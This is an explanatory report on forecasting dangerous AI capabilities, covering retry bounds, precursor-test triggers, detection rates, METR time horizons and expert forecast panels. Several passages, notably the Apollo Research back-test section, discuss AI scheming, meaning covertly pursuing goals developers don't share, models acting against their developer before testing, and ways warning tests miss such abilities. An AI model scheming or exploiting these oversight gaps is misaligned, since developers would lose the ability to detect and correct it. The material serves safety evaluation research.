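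An upper bound based on correct starting states is therefore pessimistic in this respect, which is the safer direction for a warning. But the gap also leaves room for sudden improvement. If a developer finds a better way for agents to clean up earlier mistakes or shorten their records, success on the long task could rise sharply while scores on the separate steps stay the same, and forecasters who watch only those scores would get no warning.

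### What happens with repeated attempts

Someone who wants an agent to complete a harmful task can usually let it try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much retrying matters by comparing two extreme cases, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt.

In the first case, every failure sends the agent back to the start. To complete a task with *k* milestones, it needs *k* successes in a row. Within *B* attempts, such a streak can end in *B* − *k* + 1 places. If the agent succeeds at each milestone with probability *p*, then

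P(task) ≤ (*B* − *k* + 1) × *p*^*k*.

In the second case, the agent keeps all its progress, so any *k* successes are enough. There are *B*!/(*k*!(*B* − *k*)!) ways to choose which attempts succeed, and the bound becomes

P(task) ≤ *B*!/(*k*!(*B* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k*.

Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent has 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance of passing the next milestone. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can start at 17 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most 17 × 0.01⁴, or 0.00000017. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can fall anywhere in the 20 attempts. There are 4,845 ways to place them, which raises the bound to 0.000048. The exact probability is about 0.000043, or 1 in 23,000, so completion is about 250 times as likely as when failures erase progress.

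The researchers then apply this to a record like the one for "Implement paper", with ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. If failures erase all progress, the formula gives a limit of 169 attempts, and an exhaustive computer search raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10.

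The limits change quickly with the amount of testing and the number of milestones:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Limit if failures erase progress | Limit if the agent keeps progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Increasing the number of failures from 10 to 20 multiplies the first limit by 14 but only about doubles the second. Dividing the task into six milestones instead of four would raise the first limit from 169 to more than 200,000 if the agent still failed every run. An evaluator can therefore get a much more reassuring result by dividing the same task more finely, so it matters a great deal whether the smaller steps are separate obstacles.

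Many real tasks lie between the two extremes. An agent writing a program keeps its files after a failed test, so it is closer to the second case. An attacker detected by a security team may lose all access and have to start again. The paper also gives bounds for tasks with checkpoints that save only part of the progress.

All of these limits assume that the agent never has a better chance at a milestone than it had in the test, whatever happened in its earlier attempts. An agent that learns from its failures would violate this assumption, as would the shared cause with probability *r*. The limits also assume that there is no other route to the goal. The researchers present their calculation as conditional on these assumptions because the forty failed runs can't test them.

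Another condition is that the agent gets no more resources in use than it had in the test. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Ten failures under a low cap therefore don't set an upper bound on the agent's success rate under a higher one.

### From benchmark scores to step probabilities

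Milestone tests measure an agent that already exists. Forecasting what a future model will do requires predicting its success rate on each step. Like accuracy on single tokens, these rates can be useful precursors because they start to rise while the score on the whole task is still close to zero.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) links the steps of a task to benchmark scores, which forecasters already know how to extrapolate. Murray and colleagues developed the method at SaferAI, a research organisation, mainly for cyberattacks. Their model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate the probability of success from the steps of the attack.

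For each step, the researchers choose one benchmark and order its tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to succeed at the step if a given task were the hardest the model could solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer for about five difficulty levels, discuss their answers, and revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The researchers interpolate between the levels and combine the steps by simulation.

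There is little data on actual AI-assisted attacks to check the results against. In one test of the review process, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is evidence that an expert can spot planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

Dividing a task into more, narrower steps makes each step easier to match with a benchmark and easier for an expert to think about. But asking only about specified steps can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Experts may also imagine different methods of attack for different steps, so the combined estimate may not correspond to any attack that someone could carry out.

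When one benchmark represents a step, that step's probability is a single-metric forecast. Murray and colleagues choose the benchmark with the most relevant tasks, but acknowledge that the match will often be imperfect. For example, a coding benchmark can't distinguish two models that differ only in how well they help an attacker avoid detection.

A benchmark also stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, because two models that solve every task would get the same step probability even if one were far more capable. Murray and colleagues therefore select only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. As models improve, a selected benchmark can stop meeting this criterion, and someone would then have to choose a harder one and question the experts again.

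If the same benchmark is used to estimate the chance of success at several steps, the errors in those estimates are likely to be shared. Suppose an expert thinks a given score implies a 60% chance of success at each of three steps if benchmark skill transfers well to real attacks, and 20% if it transfers badly. She considers the two cases equally likely, so her average for each step is 40%. Multiplying the three averages gives a 6.4% chance of completing all the steps. But if skill transfers well at one step, it probably does at the others too. If it transfers equally well at all three, the chance of completing them is the average of 0.6³ and 0.2³, or 11.2%. A simulation can account for this by sampling how well skill transfers once per simulated attack and using that value for all three steps. The experts then have to estimate how much of their uncertainty is shared across the steps, as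 well as the probability of success at each one.

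## Precursor tests as warning triggers

Asking experts about every step of an attack takes time, and a developer that trains new models every few months may want a simpler rule. Many developers use a trigger, which means they start preparing for a dangerous ability when a model passes a test of an easier one. A trigger is a forecast based on a single metric, and it leads directly to a decision. It works only if the easier ability appears early enough for the developer to detect it and finish its precautions before the dangerous one arrives.

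### Safety buffers and test intervals

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that developers leave a safety buffer between the warning and the danger because they can't test their models constantly. Some measure the buffer in months and others in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as additional computing power. The developer then looks for a test result that shows the model is still one buffer away from the dangerous ability.

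Suppose a developer tests its models at 1, 4 and 16 units of effective compute. The precursor appears at 5 units and the dangerous ability at 15. The test at 4 finds neither ability, and the test at 16 finds both. The precursor came first but gave no warning, because the dangerous ability followed after a threefold increase in compute and the tests were a factor of four apart.

On the same schedule, the test at 4 units would have given a warning if the precursor had appeared at 3.5 units and the dangerous ability at 10.5. If the precursor is equally likely to appear anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls within the threefold gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is ln 3/ln 4, or 79%. About one in five dangerous abilities would then appear without a warning.

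To be sure of a warning, the developer has to test at least once per threefold increase in compute, and more often if safeguards take time to build. If compute grows by half during that time, tests can be at most a factor of 3/1.5 = 2 apart. Tests at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units would detect the precursor at 8, when compute could still grow by a factor of almost 1.9 before the danger appeared.

How long a compute buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. A threefold buffer lasts nine and a half months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, but less than six months if growth speeds up to tenfold a year.

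Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) connects the buffer to the test schedule through "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised a policy with similar wording for not explaining how large the buffer was or how often the developer would test. It also objected to testing again only after a noticeable jump in performance, since by then the jump may be too large for the safeguards.

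Long intervals between tests also make it hard to learn from past models which ability came first. Howe found that an OLMo-2 model trained on 1 billion tokens had the attention head that precedes copying but could not yet copy. At the next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, the model could. Someone who had tested only the later checkpoint would have found both at once, and might have concluded that the head gives no warning.

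### When no warning comes

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways that precursor tests can fail. Testing may be too infrequent. The dangerous ability may appear without the expected precursor, so that even daily tests would give no warning. The two abilities may also arrive together because a third factor produces both.

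A better way of using an existing model could be such a factor. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type on a software security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A buffer measured in training compute would not have helped, because nobody had trained the model any further.

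A missed warning is worse when the danger is that the model itself might act against its developer than when it is that people might misuse the model. A thorough test of the finished model can still prevent the release of a model that people could misuse. But a model that acts against its developer could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone runs that test, so the developer needs a warning from an earlier or smaller model.

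Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind precursor tests unjustifiable. They show that the tests aren't guaranteed to give a warning, but they don't measure how often the tests fail to give one. Induction heads depend on their precursor to work, but nobody has found a comparable mechanism for most dangerous abilities, so developers have to test past models to see whether the precursor appears before the dangerous ability.

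### Graded warnings

A developer can also watch for several precursors, some further removed from the dangerous ability than others. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous ability down into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. In their analogy, a thief burgling a vault has to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination.

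Pistillo and Stix, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, arrange these skills in zones leading up to a "red line". Their main example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. They place a model's ability to reason about itself in an early zone and its ability to pursue goals covertly under strong oversight in a late one. They want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as a test detects it, before the model's release. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that each precursor could trigger its own precautions. Google's framework now has a simpler version of this, which sets "Tracked Capability Levels" below its critical levels for some risks.

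In the earlier example, suppose another precursor appears at 2 units. The test at 4 units would detect it while compute could still grow almost fourfold before reaching the dangerous level. The developer could then test again at 6 and 8 units instead of waiting until 16, and so detect the later precursor in time, without having to build expensive safeguards as soon as it found the first.

If a dangerous ability really requires a particular skill, a trigger based on a reliable test for that skill will never miss a model that has the ability. But it may give many false alarms, because models can have the skill without ever developing the ability. For example, in one of Howe's artificial languages, the precursor of copying formed in all ten runs where copying was impossible.

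It is also hard to know whether a precursor skill is necessary. A list of precursors usually describes one route to a capability, and a model may find another.

### How sensitive the tests have to be

So far the example has assumed that a test always detects an ability the model has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when tests are less reliable. They place every danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate *r*(*u*) at each level *u*. Suppose a model's true level has risen from a threshold *y*\* to *y*. The chance that no test has yet shown it to be above the threshold is

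P(not noticed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral runs from *y*\* to *y*. If the rate is a constant *k*, this is e^(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)).

In the paper's examples, the scale goes up to 10 and the threshold is at 5. The following rates reproduce its results:

| Tests | Detection rate | Not noticed by level 10 | Average delay if noticed (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
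| Weak at every level | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6 | 2, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6 | 0.5, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

Weak tests at every level miss the threshold crossing about as rarely as tests that are four times as sensitive but mostly stop at level 6. If the threshold is well above the level where good testing stops, the chance of missing the crossing rises to over 80%, even with the more sensitive tests.

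These examples are about noticing a dangerous level after a model has reached it. To apply the formula to a trigger, we can set the threshold at the precursor and calculate the chance that a test detects it before the model reaches the dangerous level. If the precursor is two levels below the dangerous level, a constant rate of 0.5 leaves a 37% chance of no warning, and a rate of 2 leaves a 2% chance. Better tests can therefore make up for a small gap, but they can't help if there is no gap.

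Bova and colleagues also simulate how to divide a limited testing budget. A developer that tests only for dangers just beyond its current models will increasingly underestimate the danger as models improve. One that tests only for the final threshold can't see a trend towards it, so it may decide that the danger is far off and cut its spending on tests. They recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test. They also warn that competition can reduce investment in new tests. The older tests still work well for a while, so the problem may become visible only when models are too capable for them.

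Even a good test doesn't help if the developer explains away the result. Bova and colleagues warn that a company facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms. Google's framework lets the company update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Updating the threshold makes sense after a false alarm, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to treat every alarm as false.

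Bova and colleagues assume in their model that tests never give false alarms, so the model can't show when a trigger is too sensitive. They also found it hard to estimate detection rates from published evaluations, and they expect their stronger assumptions to fail in practice. The formula is useful for comparing testing strategies, but nobody can yet use it to calculate the chance that a real trigger will miss.

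### Apollo Research's back-test

Past results can show how a trigger would have performed. In May 2024, Apollo Research built precursor tests for scheming, some measuring whether a model could reason about itself and others whether it could keep track of what someone else knew. That December it published tests of scheming itself, in which a model's assigned goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests on 22 models. Each model took every test 100 times, and each test came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

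Apollo Research tried ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds at each difficulty level to find pairs that would have worked as a trigger. A miss is a model that scores below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that the result was almost trivial, as with a precursor threshold of 0.32 and a scheming threshold of 0.85. Misses were common when the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. Apollo Research concludes that the error rates would be "unacceptably bad" where the stakes are high.

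A score of 0.3 on the precursor tests doesn't mean the same as 0.3 on the scheming tests, so a trigger can work with a precursor threshold far below the scheming threshold. But lowering the precursor threshold to avoid misses makes false alarms more likely. The researchers tried 300 pairs on the same 22 models, so even a pair that worked well would have needed testing on new models.

Straight-line fits predicted scheming scores poorly from precursor scores. The easy precursor tests predicted the easy scheming tests better than the medium or hard ones predicted their counterparts. But an evaluator who hadn't yet run the scheming tests couldn't have known which difficulty level to rely on.

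The precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a general measure of model capability. For the scheming scores, the correlation was only 0.412, which falls just short of statistical significance with 22 models. General capability therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores but only a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. If general capability were all the two sets of tests had in common, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.34, and the precursors would account for only 11% of the variation in scheming. To do better, a precursor test has to measure something more specific to scheming. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) also found more scheming in more capable models, but with large differences between tasks.

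The hard versions of the precursor tests were the most misleading. They often depended on one unexpected insight, and without a hint even very capable models missed it and scored zero. A precursor should be easier than the ability it warns of, but models did not reliably score higher on the hard versions than on scheming. A developer relying on those versions could have taken a zero as a sign of safety when it mostly reflected poor test design.

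Apollo Research describes the work as a less rigorous research note on a small number of tests, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. It says both sets of tests could be much better. It also notes that the scheming tests partly measure inclination as well as ability, since a model may be able to scheme but not do so.

That could explain some of the false alarms, because a model that could scheme but didn't would count as one. It doesn't explain the misses well, because a model that schemes successfully in a test is clearly able to, and a precursor test of ability should have detected some sign of that. Random variation between runs is also unlikely to explain large misses, since with 100 runs the standard error on any one test is at most five percentage points.

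The back-test also compares finished models with each other, whereas a trigger has to work on successive models from one developer. A precursor might rank the 22 models badly yet still appear before the capability in every company's series, or it might rank them well and appear too late. Checking this would require running both sets of tests on each series in order of release and recording when each score first crossed its threshold.

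Howe's study of individual training runs came closer to this. It allowed false alarms in at most 5% of the runs where the event never happened. In one collection of runs on arithmetic, no alarm met that limit. Some networks had learned the structure they needed but never generalised, and they showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump. Alarm thresholds also didn't transfer between arithmetic and image classification in either direction. The networks were small, but the results suggest that a developer should recalibrate a trigger for each new ability.

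### Testing for the dangerous ability directly

After its back-test, Apollo Research recommended that evaluators directly measure the ability they care about whenever they can, so they don't have to guess which precursor matters. Direct measurement worked for scheming because researchers could build a simulated setting where a model could scheme without hurting anyone.

Testing some abilities directly would be unethical, so evaluators test related knowledge instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of helping an amateur build a biological weapon. A model that passes the knowledge test may still be unable to help with the practical work, and a failure is reassuring only if the work requires the knowledge tested.

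Other direct tests take too long. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that trials with human participants can take months, while new models appear weekly. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. The paper proposes predicting uplift for new models with a weighted sum of their benchmark scores, using weights fitted to earlier trials. The sum combines several precursors, but each added benchmark requires results from more trials. A new model may also score higher on every benchmark than any model in the earlier trials, in which case the forecast would have to extrapolate.

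Even a safe and cheap direct test may give its warning too late if evaluators record only whether a model passes, because the first pass means the model already has the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends tests that show gradual improvement, for example by giving credit for milestones. A developer that considers a 50% success rate dangerous could start its precautions at 5%. The early score on the direct test then serves as the precursor, so the developer doesn't have to assume that a different skill predicts the dangerous ability. The developer still has to judge how quickly the success rate might rise from 5% to 50%, which could happen between one model and the next.

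A developer could also combine direct tests with separate precursors by tracking early scores on a direct test alongside a few simpler skills that it has good reason to think are necessary. If the simpler skills triggered a warning, the developer could run the direct test more often, and a false alarm would lead only to a little extra testing. For abilities that nobody can safely test directly, the developer has only the precursors, so it would have to start its precautions at a lower precursor score and accept more false alarms.

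## Forecasting the date: trends, panels and conditional questions

A developer that measures its safety buffer in months needs to know how much models will improve in that time, and governments preparing laws or budgets need to know when new capabilities will emerge. Forecasters usually extend a trend in past measurements or ask a panel of experts. They can also ask the experts how one event would change the probability of another.

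### Time horizons and their doubling times

One widely used trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length means how long a human expert takes, not how long the AI works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

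METR gives each agent about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR then fits the curve

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours, it is 3 hours for *β* = 1 but only 1.2 hours for *β* = 0.6.

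A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over tasks with success rates that can be very different. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can calculate a date from the current horizon *H* and the doubling time *D*:

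time to target = *D* × log₂(target/*H*).

METR (2026) published new doubling times in January, after enlarging its set of tasks. An eightfold rise takes three doublings:

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for an eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |

The longest horizon in that data was 5 hours 20 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Eight times that is about 43 hours, roughly a working week. A forecaster who uses all the models since 2019 would expect a horizon that long almost eleven months later than one who uses only models since 2024. For a 64-fold rise, their forecasts would be 21 months apart.

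The longer record contains more models but averages over years in which developers changed how they trained them. The shorter one follows recent progress more closely, but a few unusual models can shift its trend. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would put the eightfold rise two months later. METR thinks its new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

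The date also depends on the kind of work, so a forecast about "eight-hour tasks" has to specify which tasks. METR (2026) notes that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If both grow at the same rate, computer use is five to seven doublings behind, or about 15 to 19 months at the fast rate and 34 to 43 months at the slow one.

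### When models outgrow the tasks

To measure a horizon accurately, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks it can do. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the length of the rest.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, the slow trend reaches 16 hours after about ten months and the fast one after less than five. METR had first published a horizon for Opus 4.5 less than five months earlier, so the fast trend was more accurate over this period. But METR's tasks can't show whether the forecast of a 43-hour horizon is right, because none of them is longer than 30 hours.

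Near the ceiling, the result also depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. The January doubling times don't include this correction, so they are probably a little too short.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Excluding METR's public tasks cut this to just over 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on four public tasks in machine-learning research. METR also tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, which lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though it could only raise the model's success rate. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon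 almost doubled.

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its confidence intervals often extend from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If the true horizon is half the estimate, models reach any target horizon one doubling later, a delay of three months at the fast rate or six and a half months at the slow one. This delay is the same for near and distant targets, but an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling, so the growth rate matters more for distant dates.

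Both calculations assume that growth remains exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where growth might level off.

### What panels predicted for 2026

Experts can take into account reasons for a slowdown or a speed-up that aren't yet visible in a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Institute asked them for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of 2026. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The last column shows the doubling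 time that each answer implies:

| Group | Median forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 255 days |

All three groups expected slower growth than the 196-day trend, assuming 80% horizons grow about as fast as 50% horizons, as METR has found. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. New models can't lower the answer, because the question is about the longest horizon, but METR could still revise its measurement.

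The Institute also asked when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% probability of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Extending the slow trend from 1.5 hours gives August 2027, so the panel again expected growth to slow. That may be right, but results from the first few weeks were evidence against it.

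An earlier survey had a clearer result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in November and December 2025, including one for the best accuracy of any model on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve to at least 33%. Models reached the median expert's 2030 forecast about five years early.

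But the test had only 15 problems, as a reader points out in a comment on the Institute's post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Before that, the four best models had each solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best result of any model, so a lucky score is more likely. The experts probably underestimated progress, as the Institute had also found on three earlier benchmarks, but this result is too noisy to show by how much.

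Forecasters can err in the other direction, by expecting too much, when the question is about practical help instead of test scores. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had access to language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of this group to complete all three core tasks, and 12% of those with the internet alone. In the trial, 5.2% of the group with language models completed all three (about four people), as did 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

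Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%, while virologists predicted 40% and 30%. Panels have therefore underestimated models' benchmark scores and overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. These are only a handful of questions, but forecasters who see scores rising faster than expected should be careful about raising their forecasts of practical effects by the same amount.

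The wording also affects what a panel's date means. In the 2026 survey, the Institute asked for the probability that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's probability was 80%, and the median date, if the panel does come to agree, was 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts were also predicting what the panel will say, which could differ from whether such a system exists.

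### Forecasts with a condition attached

In a conditional question, experts are asked how likely an event is if some earlier result, the precursor, occurs. They estimate the probability because there are no past cases to count.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that, in the first quarter of 2026, an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This condition concerns only a test result and doesn't assume that anyone has used a model to make a pathogen.

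To get an overall probability, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the condition is. If *C* is the test result and *E* the epidemic,

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*E* | not *C*).

Suppose a forecaster agrees with both medians and gives the test result a 5% chance. Her risk without the test result must then be about 0.24%, because 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% is 0.3%. If she later changes only her probability for the test result, the overall risk changes as follows:

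| Probability of the test result | Overall risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30% |
| 20% | 0.49% |
| 50% | 0.87% |
| 100% | 1.50% |

The formula also shows whether her answers are consistent. If she puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the conditional risk at 1.5%, she can't consistently think the test result is more than 20% likely, since a higher probability would by itself raise the overall risk above 0.3%. A group's median answers needn't fit the formula even if each person's answers do, because the median for each question may come from a different person.

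*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected the result after 2030. But in April 2025, a few months after the survey, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team. This was almost a year before the date in the condition and more than five years before the median forecast.

Some of the surprise came from late testing. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, over a year before o3's result, was the first model to outscore the median virologist, though it did not outscore the best team.

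If the forecaster had learned only that the condition was met, she should have raised her estimate to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues first asked their 77 forecasters a similar question, after o3's result, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because these were partly different kinds of experts, and the definition of an outbreak also included those causing a trillion dollars in damage. One possible explanation is that forecasters in the original survey took such an early test result to imply rapid progress in everything else a would-be attacker needs. When o3 achieved it, people may have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought.

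Seeing the laboratory trial's results lowered the same risk forecast slightly, from a median of 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again. They also forecast the risk supposing that, in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, 25% of people with language models succeeded and 5% of those without. Their median was then 0.7%. They thought such a result unlikely, since their median forecast for the success rate with language models in 2026 was 7%.

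A conditional question is most useful when forecasters are unsure whether the condition will be met and would change their forecasts if it were. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median forecast was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The condition barely changed the experts' median but raised the superforecasters', removing most of the disagreement between the two groups.

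Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected them by 2027. If a forecaster gives a condition a 90% chance and an event a 20% chance, meeting the condition can raise her forecast for the event to at most 20/0.9, or about 22%, even if the event is impossible without the condition. Evaluators who want a test result to change people's forecasts should therefore choose one that isn't already widely expected.

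### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

A score can also rise so fast that a panel meeting every few months would miss most of the change. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the next model in the same standard set-up.

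Adding the gain between the first two models to the second one's score would have forecast 15%. The same calculation in log-odds, which turns an S-curve into a straight line, gives 64%. That is strikingly close to the actual score, but two points always fit a straight line, and nobody chose this method in advance. The score also isn't the probability of a single success, so there is no strong reason to expect its log-odds to rise by equal steps.

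Astra also scored 99.9% in a second set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the adapter was also far ahead when the effort was the same, by about 36 points at maximum effort and more at every lower level:

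| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's results with the adapter would have fulfilled a forecast that a model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, but its results in the standard set-up would not. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter results are closer to what users of OpenAI's products can get, because those products also retain reasoning and summarise long conversations. A forecaster can sensibly use either set-up if they choose it beforehand.

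Mixing scores from different set-ups exaggerates the trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW had in its earlier coverage, although only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. OpenAI had already found that changing two settings, but not the model, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

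ARC Prize's own expectations were also wrong. Before launching the test, it predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even on games they solved. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

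### How much data the forecasts share

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public records contain enough data for forecasts like these. The independent preprint covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and Costa stresses that it isn't a census. Training compute was available for 43 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from compute, as in the scaling fits for benchmark scores, could use only those seven systems.

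The gaps are systematic. Every selected closed model from 2026 lacked a compute estimate, so the newest frontier models are missing from any such fit. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained parameters, had a time horizon in Costa's data. METR's log lists measurements of open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so selecting different systems or including METR's older results might have produced more than seven matches.

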